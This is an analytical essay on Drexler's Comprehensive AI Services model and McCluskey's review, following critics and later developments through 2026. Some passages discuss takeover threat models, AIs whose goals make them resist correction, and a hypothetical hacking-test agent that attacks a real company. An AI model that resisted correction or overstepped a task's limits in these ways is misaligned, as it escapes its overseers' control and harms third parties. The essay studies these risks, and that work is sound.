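The economist Robin Hanson wrote about the report on 14 February, quoting Shah, Ngo and McCluskey, whom he found "only mildly persuaded" by Drexler. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson (2019) reduces the dispute to what he calls task lumpiness. A lumpy service covers a wide range of tasks that would be much less efficient to split up. All the critics accept that the connections between services are easier to see and control than the insides of services, but they disagree with Drexler because they expect efficiency to produce services broad enough to fear.

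Hanson compares this with Marx and Engels's prediction that capitalism would end in a few giant firms. Economists have studied why it mostly didn't, often under the heading "make versus buy". A firm does better to make something itself when the work needs tight coordination with its core decisions, or when it can't write a useful contract with an outside supplier. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. If large AI firms are the danger, Hanson would remove the things that favour large firms, such as the fixed costs of complying with regulation and taxes that fall on exchanges between firms but not within them.

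McCluskey guessed that people underestimate CAIS as they do markets, but he discounted the guess because Yudkowsky and Bostrom don't seem especially prone to that bias. Hanson scorns this reasoning, calling it "crazy cultish" to put much weight on how well two particular people resist a bias. The complaint is partly fair, since a bias could be common in the field even if those two were free of it. But McCluskey was partly trying to explain a disagreement in which they were the leading figures, and he didn't drop the idea. He went on to fear that scepticism about decentralised systems might doom people to learn the hard way, or to not survive the first mistake.

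Hanson's economic criterion predicts narrow services for some tasks and broad systems for others. A firm would keep essay writing, Ngo's example, in-house, because the understanding and the writing need constant coordination and nobody could write a contract dividing them. Translation done one sentence at a time is easy to contract out. Hanson's remark that much larger AI systems will need a lot of internal structure doesn't answer Ngo, who also expects structure, but of a kind that people can't interpret. Remedies for large firms are also of limited use here, since a small firm can run one broad agent and a large firm can sell a thousand narrow services.

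### Alexander on defence and misuse

Scott Alexander reviewed the report on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on 27 August. His *Book Review* (2019) explains Drexler's case by analogy with physical machines. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body, but engineers could build the car, the crane and the gun separately, and each does its job better than a body can.

Alexander thinks the model's most important feature is help against rogue agents, which McCluskey leaves out. Drexler hopes that by the time somebody builds a rogue agent, people will have superhuman services to detect it, plan against it and design weapons to fight it. McCluskey focuses on prevention, through developers who feel no need to build an agent and restrictions on the services that could become one. The two approaches are compatible, but Alexander's is more vulnerable to Dai's objection about timing,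 because the defences have to exist before the first dangerous agent does.

Alexander also gives misuse more space than McCluskey does. He mentions criminals, enemy militaries and an "infinitely-addictive super-Facebook". He connects these with a concern of Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, that AI may be much better at goals that are easy to measure, such as clicks or profits, than at vague ones, such as giving users something of real value. AI would then strengthen some of society's worst tendencies even if every service did exactly what its owner asked. McCluskey quotes Drexler's warning that abuse and economic disruption may arrive sooner than expected, but doesn't discuss who would abuse AI.

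Alexander presents automating all of AI research as a "weird idiosyncratic project" that nobody would choose first. That automation is central to Drexler's model, and McCluskey, like Drexler, expects CAIS to produce its own intelligence explosion. Someone who read only Alexander's review would think CAIS is slower and tamer than Drexler believes it to be.

Alexander closes with questions and no firm conclusion. Planning a defence against nuclear attack has few past cases to train on and seems to require something like common sense. Drexler thinks a service could have this without being an agent, and Alexander wonders whether he is right. Alexander also asks whether training in simulated worlds might produce agents more easily than services, and whether an AI can keep thinking well without choosing for itself what to look at next, as people do when they decide which book to read. If services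 are less effective than agents, he expects pressure to build agents eventually. McCluskey, writing seven months earlier, did not commit himself to that prediction.

| | Can services compete with a unified agent? | Do bounded goals stay bounded? | Who controls the services? |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCluskey | Uncertain | In clear cases; memory complicates matters | Responsible organisations, if they arrive first |
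| Shah | At first, but integrated systems later win most tasks | Probably, apart from inner optimisers | People, with services that check other services |
| Dai | Perhaps, but people could soon turn them into an agent | A planner's job may, but its plans need not | Access to lower-level services is hard to limit |
| Ngo | Not in the long run | Doubtful for an overseer | People, until efficiency removes them |
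| Hanson | Usually, unless tasks need tight coordination | Doesn't dispute Drexler's view that they do | Preferably many separate firms |
| Alexander | Unsure; expects pressure to build agents | Unsure whether thought and agency separate | Well-meaning users, but also criminals and armies |

### Trading and deterrence

Readers of the LessWrong copy of the review raised two further problems. The commenter who proposed high-speed share trading as the case for a unified agent that McCluskey couldn't think of pointed out that trading programs already act far faster than people can supervise. During the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, high-speed programs sold heavily as soon as the market began to dip. Regulators called them "clearly a contributing factor", though others credit them with much of the recovery. A reply raised the same worry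 about military AI, where each side has a strong incentive to get ahead of the other.

Trading shows that removing people can be an advantage when speed matters, but it is weaker evidence that using a unified agent is. Another commenter doubted that the fastest trading would use heavy machine learning any time soon, because the programs have too little time to compute, and said the most lucrative trades come from founding a company around an important product. Founding a company takes the broad planning of an agent, but it is slow enough that a few weeks of human checking would matter much less. McCluskey's claim survives only in a narrower form, because he still lacks an example that requires both great speed and a broad goal, though military command might turn out to be one.

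The other problem is about the owners of services. In a talk, Drexler had suggested that powerful actors with advanced services would not try to take over the world, because rivals with similar services would probably stop them and the attempt would end badly. A commenter replied that this deterrence could fail in at least two ways. One country might make a secret advance in hardware that its rivals could not match even if they stole its software, leaving them unable to stop it. Or the sides might stay equal, but each side's services might predict that whoever moved first was certain to win.

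An example with invented numbers shows why moving first matters so much. Suppose a successful attack is worth 1 to an owner, a failed one is worth −9, and leaving things as they are is worth 0. An attack with probability *p* of success is worth *p* − 9(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above 0.9. Now suppose the owner sees a 50% chance that a rival will strike first and impose the same loss of 9. Waiting is then worth −4.5, and attacking looks better than waiting once *p* passes 0.45. Fear of the rival has halved the probability of success needed to make an attack seem worthwhile, without any change in anyone's ambition or capability.

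The same commenter added that aggression short of world conquest would be hard to define, and therefore hard to deter, and that a small group with full access to the services might rule everyone else permanently. McCluskey's review does not answer either point. He worries about startups and lone hackers, and his remedy is for senior decision makers to keep the planning services to themselves, but in the commenter's scenarios those decision makers are the attackers.

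## What became of the review's predictions, 2021 to 2026

Most of the arguments in 2019 were about systems nobody had built yet, but McCluskey made a few claims that can be checked against later events. The most precise was about self-driving cars.

### The self-driving car test

In *Drexler on AI Risk*, McCluskey wrote that if CAIS is generally correct, the main driving software of a self-driving car should contain more than ten independently trained machine learning modules. He expected fewer than ten if Drexler is wrong about modularity. He had not found the number in a quick search, so he asked whether any reader knew it.

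Waymo, Tesla and Wayve, three leading developers, do not give such a count when they describe their software, but the descriptions point to fewer than ten. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model with three main parts:

- A sensor fusion encoder combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) for fast reactions.
- A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle on the road ahead.
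- A "world decoder" takes the output of both, predicts what other road users will do and generates a path for the car.

These parts are not fully independent, because error signals pass from the decoder back into the other two during training. A separate onboard layer checks each proposed path. Even if that layer counts as a module, the total is four, though this figure is uncertain because Waymo doesn't reveal how many models the layer contains.

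Tesla has gone further, replacing hand-written rules with a single end-to-end network during 2024, first for city driving and at the end of September for highways, according to Fortune (2025). Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, has said that Tesla used to prefer modules because they were much easier to debug, but found it very hard to write human values into code. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes that remark and adds that Wayve, a startup, also trains one model for the whole driving task. Its writer suspects both companies of playing down their modularity to impress investors, and notes that Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system".

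The answer might have been different when McCluskey asked. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes how early developers used one module to detect pedestrians, another to track cars and another to read traffic lights. A car built that way could easily have had more than ten modules. Waymo now calls this design "modular spaghetti" and considers it unmaintainable at scale. The change is worse for Drexler than a low count from the start would have been, because developers tried the modular design and moved away from it as their systems improved.

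By McCluskey's criterion, Drexler was wrong about modularity in self-driving cars. But modularity's appeal for safety depended only partly on the number of modules. Waymo's engineers know what each of the three parts is supposed to do and can test it separately, for example by checking whether the fusion encoder found every object in a scene. People chose the encoder's role, though training determines much of how it represents those objects, as Ngo would have expected. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov prefers "a few large components" and says the field has no consensus on whether there should be only one.

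Waymo also uses an AI critic to look for bad driving, much as Drexler wanted some services to find fault with the work of others. But Drexler wanted critics with different training and information. Waymo's driver and critic both derive from the same model, so a blind spot in that model could affect both.

### Foundation models

In *QNR Prospects* (2022), McCluskey had a more specific idea of how services might stay competitive. He was reviewing a long paper by Drexler on quasilinguistic neural representations, or QNRs, which attach learned numerical representations of meaning to words and phrases and link them in structures such as syntax trees. Many services could then build on a common store of knowledge. McCluskey thought this could let the industry create more value without making software more like an agent, though anyone who built agents could use the same store to make them learn faster.

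He also expected QNRs to be easier to inspect than a network such as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He thought the difficulty of finding a particular belief in such a network would grow roughly in proportion to the knowledge stored. He guessed that the difficulty of understanding one concept in QNRs would grow at worst with the logarithm of the number of concepts. Going from a thousand concepts to a million would then make the task about a thousand times harder in the network, but at most twice as hard with QNRs.

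McCluskey had come to think that the serious dispute was about whether people guide how an AI is divided into modules or leave it to training, which can produce modules that nobody can understand. Drexler's proposal takes many of the boundaries from language, since words already record distinctions that people find useful. McCluskey intuitively favoured this, but he suspected that human-guided modules take more effort in neural networks than in ordinary software, and he didn't know how large an obstacle that was.

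He doubted that just scaling up GPT-3 would produce human-level generality with a plausible amount of computing, possibly because each new version relearns the basics from scratch. Developers have since done much more than scale up GPT-3, so they have not tested scaling alone. But the leading systems of 2026 are still large general networks, and no shared, readable store of knowledge has replaced them.

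McCluskey also wrote that "foundation models" was not a clear enough concept to be of much value. In 2023 Matthew Barnett centred his criticism of CAIS on it. A foundation model is a large model that developers train once on very general data, then adapt to many particular tasks with little extra computing. Barnett read Drexler's report as describing a world in which developers train a new model for every task and start with the tasks that are cheapest to automate.

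Barnett used invented costs to show what this picture leaves out. In his example, automating any task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion plus $1 billion to adapt it to each task. The first task costs $1 trillion either way, but a hundred tasks cost $100 trillion from scratch and about $1.1 trillion with the general model. Automation would then come in one large lump, which Barnett called the opposite of Hanson's prediction, and only a few firms could afford the general model.

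This also explains why, as McCluskey had noticed in 2019, machine learning systems relearn a lot they could have delegated to other components. Developers reduced the waste mainly by starting many systems from the same trained network. For example, Waymo (2026) built the simulator for its cars by adapting Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind. For safety, Barnett saw a drawback and a benefit that might roughly cancel out. Flaws in a base model may spread to everything derived from it, but a handful of firms is easier to control than a whole industry. He thought the core of CAIS might survive with an update.

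One reply to Barnett, *ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected*, goes further and argues that Yudkowsky has been right so far about a single agent, partly because all copies of ChatGPT are identical. This is weak evidence, because identical copies don't necessarily have a shared aim. Each copy of a translation program, for example, only translates its own text. Copies of a more capable model would resemble a single agent if they coordinated towards a shared aim.

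Drexler also revisited his report in 2023. He admitted that language models had turned out unlike anything he had expected, since he had imagined specialised systems and a single technology could now translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He still thought his abstract model fitted reality "quite well", because a service is defined by its task, and prompts or further training can restrict a general model to a focused role. This is consistent with the original report, but the argument now relies mostly on bounded tasks, whereas the report had also relied on modularity.

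He also softened his position on agents. Language models, he wrote, suggest that "general agentic systems may be more directly accessible than previously thought", and he expected people to build them, although he still knew of no persuasive argument that they were more valuable than services. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to his newer essays, notes that he says little about when people would want agents or about the trend towards very big models that only a few players can build. These two developments have done the most to undermine the 2019 picture.

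### Has the fire alarm gone off?

McCluskey's fire alarm is the point at which bounded tasks are no longer enough and AI developers "need to switch to broad utility functions in order to compete". He wrote that this would be a clear sign that AI risks are high and that something is wrong with CAIS.

By 2026 developers were selling AI agents that work alone or in large teams and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The argument that the alarm has gone off rests on competition. All the leading developers build agents, which suggests that none thinks it can compete without them. McCluskey's *Corrigibility should be an AI's Only Goal* warns that AI labs are on track to give very capable AIs goals that conflict with corrigibility. Such goals would give an AI a reason to resist correction, which means it would care about more than its next output.

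The case against is that a long task can still be narrow. An agent that spends a day repairing a program has a goal about that program, and it can stop when the repair is done. Customers who want such jobs finished give developers a reason to make services more capable, but not necessarily to give them aims of their own. The trigger also requires that developers *need* broad goals, and the popularity of agents doesn't establish that. This seems the better answer on McCluskey's wording.

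However, the wording may matter less than he hoped. A developer might test an agent's hacking skills by telling it to break into a practice network, but mistakenly leave the test connected to the internet. The agent could then attack a real company while doing exactly the job its testers had set.

In this example, as with Minsky's chess machine, a bounded task produces unbounded behaviour without requiring a broad goal, so an alarm triggered only by broad goals could miss the danger. A fire alarm is also supposed to make experts agree, so it fails if they still argue about whether it has sounded.

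McCluskey dropped this trigger when he returned to the subject in *AI Fire Alarm Scenarios* (2021). He defined a fire alarm roughly as something that would make 90% of AI researchers sound more worried than Brian Christian, who wrote a popular book on AI alignment. He gave probabilities for about a dozen overlapping scenarios and said he didn't plan to defend the numbers. Five of the scenarios are easy to compare with later events.

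| Scenario | Chance of a real alarm | Chance of a false alarm, or of trouble without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| New leaders in AI research are as worried as their predecessors, and a consensus forms | 15% | Not given |
| Venture capitalists put billions into brand-new AI companies | 20% | 15% |
| AI companies have computing budgets of about $100 billion a year | 20% | 10% |
| Self-rewriting malicious software does more harm than intended | 10% | 60% |
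| AI assistants or employees conspicuously misbehave | 30% | 30% |

The spending has arrived, at least approximately. The largest technology companies now each invest about $100 billion a year, much of it in data centres. Not all of this is for AI computing, and spending doesn't show that 90% of researchers are alarmed. McCluskey also expected AI employees to cause a few spectacular problems, but only shortly before full human-level AI, too late to give much warning. If so, the alarm he considered most likely would come late.

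### Who builds it first

In 2019 McCluskey wrote that if he knew AI required expensive hardware, he might be confident that large, relatively risk-averse institutions would develop the first human-level AI. The spending on leading models supports the condition about hardware, since a lone hacker can't pay to train one.

But the hacker may not need to train a model, because some developers publish the weights of theirs, the numbers that make up a trained network. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware to run the model can adapt it without repeating the original training. Expensive training therefore protects a lead only until somebody publishes a comparable model. The sooner that happens, the less chance responsible people have to build the defences Drexler hoped for.

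The second half of McCluskey's hope, that the institutions developing AI would be risk-averse, has fared worse. His argument about incentives depended on the first developers being careful as well as large, but by October 2025 he saw AI companies as "reckless enough that we ought to be unsure of their sanity".

### Recursive improvement in practice

These companies now use AI to develop AI. So far the process looks more like Drexler's recursive improvement than like recursive self-improvement, because models write code and produce training data that developers use to train another model, and the old model does not rewrite itself. In 2023, Drexler cited language models that generate training data for other language models as an early example, but he added that strongly recursive research had not yet happened.

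In 2019 he imagined many specialised tools, each automating a piece of research, but a general model can now work on most of the pieces. If a model could replace the best researchers, copies of it might plan the experiments, run them and train its successor. This would still be recursive improvement in Drexler's sense, since no network would modify itself. But much of the protection he expected from varied parts would be gone.

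McCluskey advised against claiming that anyone knows whether AI improves faster when people use AI to develop it or when it redesigns itself without them. That advice has held up reasonably well. AI now helps people produce better AI, but that doesn't show how fast an AI would improve by redesigning itself.

### McCluskey's later views

McCluskey has kept several ideas from CAIS, but he relies less on developers following them out of habit. In *IABIED* (2025), he criticised Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book divides intelligence into prediction and steering, where steering is the ability to bring about chosen outcomes. McCluskey wants companies to aim for AIs with superhuman prediction in some areas and weak steering. People would use these AIs to forecast the results of different AI strategies.

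This is close to the 2019 example of a translation program, which combines great knowledge with a narrow goal. McCluskey thought then that developers were mostly keeping goals narrow anyway. Now he was asking them to change course, because much of the progress in steering had come from efforts aimed specifically at steering. Dai's objection to planning services applies here too, because a good forecast of which strategy works is most of a plan, and someone in a hurry can carry it out without review.

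McCluskey was also 60% confident that the path to safety involves a focus on corrigibility. In 2019 he had described CAIS as a way to preserve the corrigibility of existing systems for a while. In *Corrigibility Scales To Value Alignment* (January 2026), he argued that corrigibility is all people need to keep an AI permanently aligned with its principal, the person or group it serves, though he labelled the argument speculation. Such alignment does not protect against a principal with bad intentions, the problem LessWrong commenters had raised about the owners of services.

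He had meanwhile begun to think of fire alarms as events that move governments. In October 2025 he put the chance that one would significantly change AI policy above 50%, but said it would be about 5% if he expected takeoff to be as sudden as MIRI imagined. In *Financial Costs of an AI Pause?* (May 2026), he modelled a two-year international pause starting in 2028. His median estimate was an immediate 27.8% fall in the S&P 500 index of American shares. He expected losses of that size to create moderate political pressure to weaken the pause. He thought a pause more likely than most people did, and was gradually selling some of his AI shares.

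In *Plan A, by AI-2040* (July 2026), McCluskey reviewed and largely endorsed Plan A, a proposal by the people who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Under the plan, governments agree to slow AI development and make companies share their research. Around 2035, when AI matches top human experts at almost all tasks, governments nearly stop further gains in its cognitive abilities. The authors guess that in 2040 people will hand control to AIs they trust. McCluskey was about 70% confident that the plan would produce a world of many roughly equal AIs with different aims. He also thought, with low confidence, that warnings were "approximately on track" to frighten governments into something like the plan.

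His 50% estimate from 2019 was about whether CAIS and normal vigilance would prevent a catastrophe, and none of these figures updates it. The 60% is about a direction for research, and the 70% is about the result of an international agreement that nobody has signed.

In 2019 McCluskey also hoped that responsible organisations would have a head start, but Plan A would deliberately shrink the leaders' advantage by sharing research. That makes enforcement essential, and McCluskey wrote that he had become more nervous about whether governments could suppress secret projects. He expects AI to make political decisions more thoughtful, but in Plan A this happens only just in time, and he is quite uncertain how soon it will happen or how soon governments will need it.
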